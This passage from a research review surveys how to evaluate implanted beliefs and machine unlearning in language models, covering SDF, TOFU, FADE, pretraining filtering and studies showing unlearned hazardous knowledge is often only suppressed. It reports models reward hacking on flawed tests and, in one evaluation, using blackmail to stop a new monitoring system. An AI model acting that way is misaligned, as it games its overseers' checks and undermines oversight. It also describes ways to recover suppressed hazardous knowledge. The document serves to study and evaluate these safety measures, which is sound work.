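The training also caused other damage. gpt-oss-120b failed to stop after 2% to 10% of its answers and produced random tokens or text that looked like a training document. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had almost no such failures. Some of Apollo's models also scored lower on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. One likely cause is that SDF trains a finished chat model on documents without chat format. A placebo change with neutral documents would show how much of the damage is unrelated to the added fact.

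### A belief that fails in later training

The strongest evidence that added beliefs are shallow comes from training a model again after SDF. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. A model that learns to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny asked whether SDF could give the model the same message before that training.

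Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The resulting model passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It expressed the new view in direct answers and applied it in related tasks, and it held the view more often than the original model when challenged and in debate. It also judged examples of its own cheating more favourably. Jose and Stastny counted ambiguous answers as failures to show the belief, which is stricter than leaving them out.

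Next, they trained the model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. The prompt described two ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. The researchers then scored the model on ten measures of bad behaviour, including whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law.

After learning to cheat, the SDF models ended up worse than models without the implanted belief. If the belief had worked like the instruction, learning to cheat would have done little further harm. The SDF models' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without SDF. If SDF made no difference, the chance of all four SDF runs scoring higher than all five others would be about 0.8%.

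Part of this gap existed before the models learned to cheat. SDF alone had raised the score from about 0 to about 0.9 on one measure, a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Leaving out that measure gives a fairer picture of what the later training did:

| Model | Score before learning to cheat | Score afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
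| Llama with the implanted belief | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

When the researchers trained the SDF model on a version of the problems that it couldn't cheat on, its score rose only to 0.334. Most of the increase therefore came from learning to cheat rather than from further training itself.

SDF worked better in another experiment, where the documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the results of an action determine whether it is right. The original model had no such link. The SDF model gave consequentialist reasons much more often after it learned to cheat, while neither SDF nor the later training had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association that shapes later learning, but is less effective at overriding an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

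Another explanation is that the implanted belief didn't quite match the later behaviour. The published sample document praises AI systems that find loopholes *and report them*, whereas the programming problems rewarded models for using loopholes to pass. A model could sincerely believe that finding and reporting loopholes is good and still treat using them to pass as cheating. The model's approval of its own cheating counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The experiment also used one model, one set of problems and far less text than pretraining. Even so, it shows that the usual tests of belief can fail to predict the effects of further training. A developer who plans to train a model further should repeat the tests after a trial run of that training.

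### What should count as belief?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has a belief if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. On this view, baking tasks and debates test belief directly, and nothing about the model's internal state could overturn their results. *Shallow Beliefs* would then show only that a model's behaviour before further training is a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

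Others would say that belief depends on what the model represents internally. A model might defend a claim without believing it, as an actor can defend a character's opinions without sharing them. This view is useful if internal measurements predict behaviour that the model's answers don't reveal.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a case in which they did. They trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts. For each copy, they calculated how far a truth probe still favoured the true version:

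surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated statements

One experiment used training answers from a model instructed to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. All the finetuned copies then stated the false fact, so their answers to direct questions didn't distinguish them. But the copies that retained the most belief in the truth gave the most harmful answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions, leaving out a fact about Pluto that did not fit the pattern, and 0.77 on another.

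In a second experiment, they generated the answers from a coherent story in which the false fact was true, much as SDF does. Most copies then favoured the false version internally, and for 11 of the 12 facts they behaved better than the copies from the first experiment. The probe's measurements didn't explain all of this improvement, because the copies trained on the story tended to behave better even at the same level of surviving belief. Jose and Stastny used only behavioural tests, so a probe might have given some warning of their result.

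A probe of the model's internal activations may measure something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* raises the possibility that truth probes track how coherent or likely a statement is. Even a probe that does detect truth shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it answers.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an SDF belief takes essentially the same methods as checking any other belief of a model, and raises the same worries about role-play and changes of context. A sensible standard is therefore whether the model treats an added fact as it treats its ordinary knowledge. The simulated web search test included this comparison by measuring how easily the original model gave up true facts. The same control would improve the tests of debate and later training. The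 developer could implant a true fact with the same number of documents and see whether it holds up any better.

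## What should a model with knowledge removed be compared with?

The right behaviour is harder to specify after removing a fact than after adding one, because a developer who adds a fact knows what the changed version should say about it. Suppose the clothes shop trained its agent on old chats, and 100 former customers ask the shop to delete their records. The staff finetune the agent to forget the records, then ask both versions what size each customer wears. The baseline version is nearly always right and the changed version never is. The finetuning clearly changed something, but the staff can't tell whether the agent now behaves as if it had never seen the records. An agent that had never seen them would often be right just by guessing "medium".

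Researchers call the training data a model should forget the *forget set*, and the rest the *retain set*. A *retain-only model* is trained from scratch on just the retain set, so it shows how the agent would have behaved without the records. Suppose the shop trains a retain-only model and also tries two ways of making the original agent forget the records. Each version answers one question per customer.

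| Version | Right size | Wrong size | No answer | Distance from the retain-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 35 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Baseline version | 98 | 2 | 0 | 63 |
| Changed version that refuses | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Changed version that guesses | 30 | 62 | 8 | 5 |

The distance is the number of answers that would have to move to another column to match the retain-only model. The version that refuses scores a perfect zero on the forget set, but it is further from the retain-only model than the unchanged agent was. The version that guesses still gets 30% right and is almost indistinguishable from the retain-only model on this measure. An agent that refuses only when asked about certain people also reveals whose records the shop deleted.

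### The formal definition

Training involves random choices, so retraining without the forget set could produce many slightly different models. The formal definition of approximate unlearning therefore compares two probability distributions over models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual version, which comes from work on protecting individual records in databases. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Let A be a model trained on D without F, and U the model that an unlearning method produces from one trained on all of D. For every set R of possible models, the method must satisfy

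Pr[U in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A in R] + δ

Pr[A in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U in R] + δ

The numbers ε and δ set how much the distributions may differ, and if both are zero, the distributions must be identical. For example, let R be all the models that complete a deleted phone number correctly, and suppose 10% of retrained models do so. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the unlearning method must produce such a model between about 8% and 12% of the time, so a method that never produced one would fail.

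Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. The remaining training data has many circles but few stars, so a model retrained on it still recognises the two circles but gets the star wrong. A successful unlearning method should give the same result, because it removes only what the model knew from training on those three examples.

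Checking this definition takes more than one model, because it concerns all the models that a method might produce. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) thought this would take too much computation for language models, and in *TOFU* they designed a test that needs only one retain-only model.

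### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU consists of 20 questions and answers, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 fictitious authors. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. The developer can therefore train the retain-only model with little compute, by finetuning an ordinary pretrained model on the remaining authors.

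Even here, a model without the knowledge doesn't score zero. One of TOFU's measures is ROUGE, the share of the correct answer's wording that also appears, in the same order, in the model's answer. Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 before it had seen anything about the authors and 0.98 after finetuning on them. An unlearned model that scored near zero would therefore be behaving differently from a model that had never learned about them.

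The main test uses the *truth ratio*, which compares how likely the model finds wrong and right answers to a question q:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer | q)^(1/length)

The average covers five wrong answers. If an author writes historical fiction, for example, a wrong answer might say romance instead. The exponents keep long answers from scoring lower just because of their length. The right answer is paraphrased because training inflates the probability of the exact wording. If the model gives the right answer a score of 0.6 and the wrong ones an average of 0.15, the ratio is 0.25. A model that doesn't favour the right answer has a ratio of about 1 or more.

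The tester calculates the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain-only model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two collections of ratios by finding the value x at which the share of ratios below x differs most between them. The p-value, called the *forget quality*, is the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution.

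A low value means the test distinguishes the unlearned model from the retain-only one, so the unlearning has failed. Maini and colleagues got a value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a retain-only model with one trained on all the authors, and 0.90 when they compared two different models trained and tested on the same authors. None of the four unlearning methods they tried reached 0.05 when the forget set contained two authors. Some models scored well with larger forget sets, but by then they had become useless for other questions.

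A high forget quality is weak evidence when the forget set is small. A largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with two authors (40 questions), but about 2 × 10⁻⁷ with 20 authors (400 questions). Scores from forget sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. An equivalence test would be fairer.

Small improvements in the score can also mislead. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made a Llama model unlearn two authors by gradient ascent, which reverses training to make the right answers less likely. Forget quality rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, but the model still gave some of the answers it was meant to forget word for word. A value of 10⁻⁵ is still a clear failure by TOFU's standard, so it would be a mistake to read the rise as partial success. The score also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the paraphrased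 answers with the exact ones from training.

Cho and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed list of answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from each model and calculate how much less likely the other model finds them:

FADE = E[log(P_retain / P_unlearned)] + E[log(P_unlearned / P_retain)]

The first average is over the retain-only model's answers and the second is over the unlearned model's. Two identical models score zero. Retain-only models trained with different random seeds score slightly above zero, which gives a realistic target. None of the five unlearning methods came close to that target, and two moved further from it as unlearning continued.

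One question asks for the profession of a fictitious author's father. Three retain-only models gave the guess "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. The closest unlearned model gave it a probability of about one in a billion. The unlearned models mostly repeated a single word, wrote gibberish or gave an "I don't know" answer. One answered that he was a civil engineer, which is just as plausible as a dermatologist, but the retain-only model gave that sentence an extremely low probability. FADE therefore penalises wording and guesses that are unlikely under the retain-only model, as well as signs of the deleted knowledge.

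### How much do retrained models differ from each other?

A single retain-only model may be unusual by chance, so Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten and used the range of differences among them as the reference. They worked with small image classifiers that had to forget one class of image. They explain that comparing the unlearned model with the original shows how much it has changed, and comparing it with the retain-only models shows whether it has changed in the right way.

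They compared the models' internal representations as well as their answers. Their main measure of similarity is 1 when two models represent a set of images in the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) | Similarity to retrained models on the forgotten class |
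|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.4 | 0.58 |
| Another retrained model | 0.0 | 98.7 | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.52 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 97.9 | 0.09 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.60 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 98.4 | 0.63 |

Zero is the right score in this experiment, because a classifier that has never seen an example of a class doesn't learn to choose it. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the four unlearning methods in the table from retraining, but the similarity scores can. Pairs of retrained models mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84, and an extra retrained model that the researchers kept aside as a control fell within that range. All seven methods they tested fell outside it, and SCRUB and Amnesiac were less similar to the retrained models than the original model was.

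It is less clear how much this matters. Yong and colleagues prove that two models can give identical answers while representing the inputs differently, so a mismatch needn't affect anything a user sees. It may matter if someone trains the model further, since models from two of the methods relearned the class sooner than retrained models did. Yong and colleagues also point out that a score inside the range doesn't prove complete forgetting, because another measure might reveal a difference.

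The order of training also affects the comparison. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then ran the same unlearning procedure on each. In one Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the targeted answers by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but only by 2.9 when it had learned them last. They also prove that, for a simple linear model, gradient ascent drives two models with different training histories further and further apart, so they can't both end up close to the same retrained model.

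The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone, and it assumes one reference for both training histories. A developer who retrains in the original order has a separate reference for each history, and a method might still come close to the right one. But the result still means that the developer needs a record of that order, and that a method which worked on one model may fail on another trained on the same data.

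Ten retrained models are affordable for small classifiers but not for large language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test that needs no retrained model. It relies on the idea that training on a group of examples leaves a statistical link between the model's responses to them. The test works as follows:

1. The tester splits part of the forget set into two random halves and measures how strongly the model's internal responses to one half depend on its responses to the other.
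2. The tester shuffles one half 200 times to get a distribution of this measure.
3. The tester does the same with a small set that the model certainly trained on and another that it certainly didn't.
4. If the forget set's distribution is closer to that of the unseen set, the unlearning passes.

The test was checked on retrained models, where the images each model had seen were known. With one network on CIFAR-10 and 5% of the data removed, the test scored 0.87 out of 1 for sets of 400 images and 0.99 for sets of 2,000. With a weaker network, 20% of the data removed and sets of 400, it scored only 0.45. The test therefore suits large deletions better than the deletion of one customer's record. It is also narrower than a comparison with a retrained model, because a model's outputs could stop showing that it was trained on the forget set and still differ from a retrained model's outputs.

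### Should "unlearning" always imply a reference?

Many papers that use the word "unlearning" make no comparison with a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to claims that a model closely matches one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would use other names for training a model to refuse, making certain answers less likely or overwriting a fact. They point out that on WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, a lower score is treated as success and there is no retrained model for comparison. Some papers use TOFU's questions but leave out its retain-only model.

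Triantafillou and colleagues make a similar distinction but use the terms differently. They call removing particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set contains only samples. The reference for unlearning is a model trained without any example of the concept, though in practice it may be impossible to list all those examples. If the forget set contains every example, the two goals are the same.

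Both proposals require naming the reference, which matters more than the choice of words. If retraining a leading model is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues say a developer can use a substitute and state its limits. The substitute could be a copy saved before the model saw the forget set, or a smaller model retrained without it.

Another objection is that a retrained model may invent a plausible answer when users would be better off with a refusal. Yoon and colleagues accept this, but treat refusal as a different goal from removing the data's influence. If the clothes shop only wants to keep its former customers' sizes private, the version that refuses may be the better product. The retain-only model is the wrong comparison for that goal, because it gives the right size 35% of the time.

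### Building the reference by filtering

There is rarely a ready-made list of the documents that contain dangerous knowledge, so three groups have built references by filtering the pretraining data and training models from scratch with and without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues did this for dangerous biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiment. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It used models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text.

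| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 6.9 billion | Undisclosed ("medium") | 8 million to 3 billion |
| Material removed | Documents on dangerous biology | Documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Viral proteins |
| Effect on the target | Close to chance on the harder question format | 33.7% to 30.8% correct, where chance is 25% | Worse predictions, especially in larger models |
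| Effect on other abilities | No overall loss found | No significant loss | Almost none |
| After further training on the target | Held up for much of 10,000 steps | Not tested | Gap closed for about $80 or less |

O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. They had to fix the test before measuring the effect, because always picking the longest of the four answers got 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

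The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report at Anthropic is smaller than it sounds. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, and filtering lowered that by 2.9 points. Because the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to remove, the experiment couldn't have shown a large drop. Trial results can also be a poor guide to choosing a filter. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in a trial on generated text did worse on real pretraining data, and adding it as a second stage left the model with slightly more of the unwanted knowledge than no filtering.

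The protein study has the best evidence on unrelated abilities, because Maiwald and colleagues ran an equivalence test. Filtering changed the prediction error on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008, and the test showed that the true change was within 0.02. At 650 million weights, the error on viral proteins rose by about 0.4. The models' ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins fell significantly only in the two largest sizes, so testing only small models would not have revealed the loss.

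An average over all viruses would also be misleading, because one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened predictions about mutations. The unfiltered models had performed best on that family, so their performance could drop the most there.

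The two studies that tested further training show that a filter can be much more durable than methods applied after training and still be cheap to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues finetuned their models for 10,000 steps, on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, and found that filtering held up more than ten times longer than the other methods. Maiwald and colleagues describe those 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to undo the filter, and estimate the cost at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text. In their own experiment, the cost of closing the gap between filtered and unfiltered models rose with model size but stayed low. This weakens filtering as a safeguard, but not as a reference, since the comparison uses the models as they are before anyone trains them further.

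### What filtering cannot isolate

A filtered model can infer some of the removed knowledge from the data that remains. In the protein study, increasing the unfiltered model from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the correlation between its predictions about mutations in viral proteins and laboratory results by 0.196. The same increase in size raised the correlation by 0.071, or 36% as much, for a model that had seen no viral proteins, presumably because viral and non-viral proteins have patterns in common. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that a simple linear probe can detect signals of the excluded material in what filtered models have learned. The behavioural difference between the paired models therefore understates how much the unfiltered model knows about the subject.

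Filters also remove too much. O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones, so their strictest filter removed a good deal of ordinary science. If a filtered model did worse at school biology, the comparison alone couldn't show whether losing the dangerous documents or the harmless ones was the cause.

Something also has to replace the removed text, because a model trained on less data might be worse at everything. Chen and colleagues drew extra documents from a larger pool. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text, and in one version they replaced the documents removed from the final training stage with scientific ones that had passed a second check. Maiwald and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed, so their filtered models trained more on non-viral proteins. This may be why the two largest filtered models were 0.6 to 0.7 percentage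 points better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch.

Each comparison therefore measures the combined effect of removing one body of text and adding another. To help separate the two, the developer could train a third model as a placebo, removing the same number of randomly chosen science documents and filling the gap in the same way. Any ability that the third model also gained or lost would have nothing to do with the dangerous material.

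## Is unlearned knowledge gone or only suppressed?

A model that stops giving a piece of information may still have it in its weights. Suppose the clothes shop's agent no longer tells anyone what size former customers wear. If the finetuning only suppressed the sizes, a differently worded question or a little more training might bring them back, but nobody can recover them from the agent if they are gone. The training objectives of the main unlearning methods reward both outcomes equally.

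### What the main methods reward

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training. For each question x and answer y in the forget set, it adjusts the weights to lower

L = average of log P(y | x)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the method keeps pushing an answer down long after the model has stopped giving it. This can ruin the model's other abilities.

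*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, weakens the push as it succeeds. It lowers

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))^β)

where P₀ is the probability before unlearning and β is a constant. The effect on the weights is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β). This factor starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.4 once the answer is a million times less likely than before.

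*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Let h be the vector that represents a token at a chosen layer, and h₀ the same vector before unlearning. RMU lowers

L = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on other text

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the vectors along it, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term trains the model to produce meaningless internal activity on the material to be forgotten, and the second trains it to keep its internal activity on other text unchanged.

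None of these formulas measures whether the weights still contain the information. For example, a model's middle layers might give the right answer a score of 5 and three wrong answers 2 each, which makes the right answer 87% likely. If a later layer learns to subtract 6 from the right answer's score, its probability falls below 2%. Gradient ascent and NPO reward this change as much as any other that lowers the probability equally, even though the middle layers still produce the right answer. A model that recognises the forbidden topic and then scrambles its own activity would satisfy RMU equally well. Erasing the knowledge could also satisfy the formulas, so a developer needs other evidence to tell whether it was erased or only suppressed.

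### Asking the questions differently

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, found in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* that models could score well on a standard test while retaining a great deal of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The researchers finetuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Two of them, SPUL and ICUL, only add material to the prompt, so they can't erase anything. The others were NPO, a simplified version called SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

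The researchers calculated forget quality, the p-value from the comparison with a retain-only model. They then asked models unlearned with the four methods that change the weights the 40 questions about two forgotten authors, in eight altered styles and with repeated attempts. A judge model rated how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and they counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

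| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Answers recovered, 2 authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |

The "unprotected base model", presumably the model after it had learned about the authors and before any unlearning, had a recovery rate of 87.5%. SimNPO's recovery rate was only 13 points lower, despite its almost perfect forget quality. Microsoft Research's summary, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between seeming to forget information and making it hard to recover.

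Forget quality is probably high because it depends on the probabilities of fixed answers and not on what the model writes. The small number of questions doesn't explain it, because NPO, SimNPO and AltPO also scored above 0.94 with 20 authors and 400 questions. In one of the eight styles, the questions were worded almost plainly, and this still recovered 78% to 83% of the answers.

The recovery rates are probably too high, though. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten replies, seven of which the judge had counted as recoveries. Two of those seven were wrong. In one, the model said an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this 0.74, perhaps because the sentence had the same form as the correct one. The judge had also missed one real recovery. Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's ratings closely matched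 the amount of wording shared with the correct answer, but a false answer in the right form can score well on both measures.

Some of the recovered facts may be guesses. One is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that had never read about him might well guess. The researchers didn't put the same altered questions to a retain-only model, so nobody knows how many of the recoveries are guesses. Other replies are hard to explain as guesses, such as a whole sentence that a model treated with NPO reproduced about how another author's parents had influenced his style. The methods also leaked on different questions, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. This is slight evidence against guessing as the main cause, since an obvious guess should appear in every model, but a noisy judge would also lower the correlations.

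Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered far less. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (3%) shared enough wording with the correct answer to pass a set threshold. This measure can miss correct answers that are worded differently, and the low rate is weak evidence of forgetting without the untreated model's rate on the same questions for comparison.

Averaging over question styles can also hide a method's weakest point. RMU's recovery rate ranged from 70% with multiple-choice questions to 95% with another style. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore scores each method by the highest accuracy across a varied set of question styles. This maximum is more useful than an average to a developer worried about determined users, because such users will keep whichever style works.

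### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Questions can reveal only knowledge that the model can still be led to express. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that doesn't depend on finding the right question. They split the facts a model was supposed to have lost into two groups, retrained the model on one group, and tested it on the other. The facts had to be independent, as the birthdays of unrelated people are, so that knowing some wouldn't help the model guess the rest.

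For the shop, the staff would retrain the agent on the sizes of 50 deleted customers and then ask about the other 50. The retraining data contains nothing about the other 50. Suppose the agent gave the right size for 98% of them before unlearning, 30% after unlearning, and 85% after retraining. The rise from 30% to 85% can't have come from the retraining data, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning. If unlearning had erased the sizes, the agent would have learned only the 50 sizes in the retraining data and would still be guessing the others.

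The staff should give a retain-only agent the same retraining, because it would improve too if the new data taught something general, such as that most customers wear a medium. This control also gives a fairer measure of recovery. Dividing 85 by 98 gives 87%, but the retain-only agent, which never saw the records and guesses 35% correctly, would score 36% by that calculation. Subtracting its 35% from both figures gives a recovery of (85 − 35) / (98 − 35), or 79%.

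Deeb and Roger found that, for information learned in pretraining, this retraining brought accuracy on facts not used in the retraining back to 88% of its level before unlearning. They also warn that tests on facts added by extra finetuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretraining knowledge. Gupta and colleagues used such finetuning to teach their models about the authors in their tests, so pretraining knowledge might be even easier to recover than what they tested.

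The test works less well for skills. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that a developer could remove skills in the same way as facts, since a skill like writing Python depends on knowing facts like its syntax. But retraining the model on half of a set of Python exercises would teach it the syntax needed for the other half, so success on the other half wouldn't show that anything had survived unlearning. The developer would have to check whether the model relearns the skill faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

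### Looking inside the unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap looked directly for surviving knowledge in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used the cybersecurity questions in WMDP to examine publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

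*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), reports that some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP, which normally asks a model to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers also removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to the article, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

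O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, did no better than guessing on biology questions in a similar format. This difference would be expected if filtering had kept the knowledge out and unlearning had mostly disrupted the choice of a letter. But the two studies used different models and subjects, and some WMDP questions can be answered from the options alone, so a model never trained on cybersecurity would probably rank some of the right answers first too. Running such a model on the same questions would show how much of the result is due to surviving knowledge.

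Experiments on individual neurons strengthen the case that the knowledge is only suppressed. A *neuron* here is a unit in a layer's MLP that adds a fixed vector, scaled according to the text, to the model's internal activity. In several models, restoring only a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. One tested model had about 460,000 neurons, according to 新智元.

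Those few dozen neurons seem to have been blocking answers that the model stored elsewhere, since a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that facts are spread over many neurons. 新智元 reports that for 15 of the 18 facts tested, making the model lose a single fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons.

The methods hid knowledge in two main ways. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then be outweighed near the output, much like the score of 5 in the invented example. These methods increased the activity of neurons that respond to all kinds of text to between 3 and 50 times its original level, or hundreds of times in TAR's case.

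In other models, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption in the internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way, including CUT, an early method from the creators of WMDP. The Center for AI Safety had stated in its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark* that CUT reduced scores to chance and that adversarial prompts couldn't extract the knowledge. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled one overall shift in the internal activity of models treated with CUT or a method called K-FADE, the right answer came first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

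RMU showed a similar weakness soon after its release. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that RMU works mostly by adding "junk" to the model's internal activity when the hazardous topic comes up. Removing the junk restored much of the hazardous knowledge, but not all. They suggest that RMU also has a deeper effect that keeps the remaining knowledge inaccessible. A model can therefore have some knowledge hidden and some erased, and the useful question is how much of each.

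Unlearning rarely suppresses knowledge simply by making a model refuse. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* (2026) tested six kinds of model trained to forget hazardous biology and found a clear internal mechanism for refusal in only one. Switching off that mechanism cut the model's refusals from 98% to 0%. A developer who checks an unlearned model only for refusal will therefore miss most cases of suppressed knowledge.

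### Building removal into training

According to *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a little finetuning undoes most unlearning methods because they change the weights only slightly. The structure behind the ability is still there, so further training only has to reconnect it. The paper proposes *distillation*, an additional training run in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of the suppressed one. The new model learns the visible behaviour but has no obvious way to learn knowledge that never shows in those outputs.

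Another approach is to plan for removal before the model learns the material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined what a model learned from dangerous text to a designated set of weights, which they could then remove. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after a conventional unlearning method. Anthropic and AE Studio have extended the idea with GRAM, which gives a model a separate removable compartment for each category of knowledge with both useful and harmful applications. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

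The evidence that knowledge has been removed comes from failed attempts to bring it back. Researchers can inspect the weights directly for the knowledge only in very small networks. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies unlearning in two-layer networks that have learned logical formulas, because the parts of each formula are visible in the first layer's weights. For a language model, a developer has to rely on indirect tests, and each supports a different claim.

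| Test | If the knowledge appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | The model still gives it to anyone who asks | People who ask plainly will rarely get it |
| Many question styles, with the worst result reported | Some users can get it by asking | These styles fail with this many attempts |
| Probabilities of the full answers | The model still favours the right answer | The model no longer favours it, though it may do so after retraining |
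| Changes to internal activity | The model was blocking knowledge it still had | The researchers didn't find a block that they could lift |
| Retraining on independent facts | The other facts were still in the weights | This amount of retraining doesn't restore them |

A successful recovery is stronger evidence than a failed one. One convincing recovery, checked against a retain-only model, proves that the knowledge survived. A failed recovery shows only that one method didn't work, though the claim that the knowledge is gone becomes more plausible as stronger attempts fail. The retain-only model is useful here too. If the unlearned model needs as much retraining as one that never had the knowledge, the comparison gives no evidence that the knowledge survived.

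### When suppression may be enough

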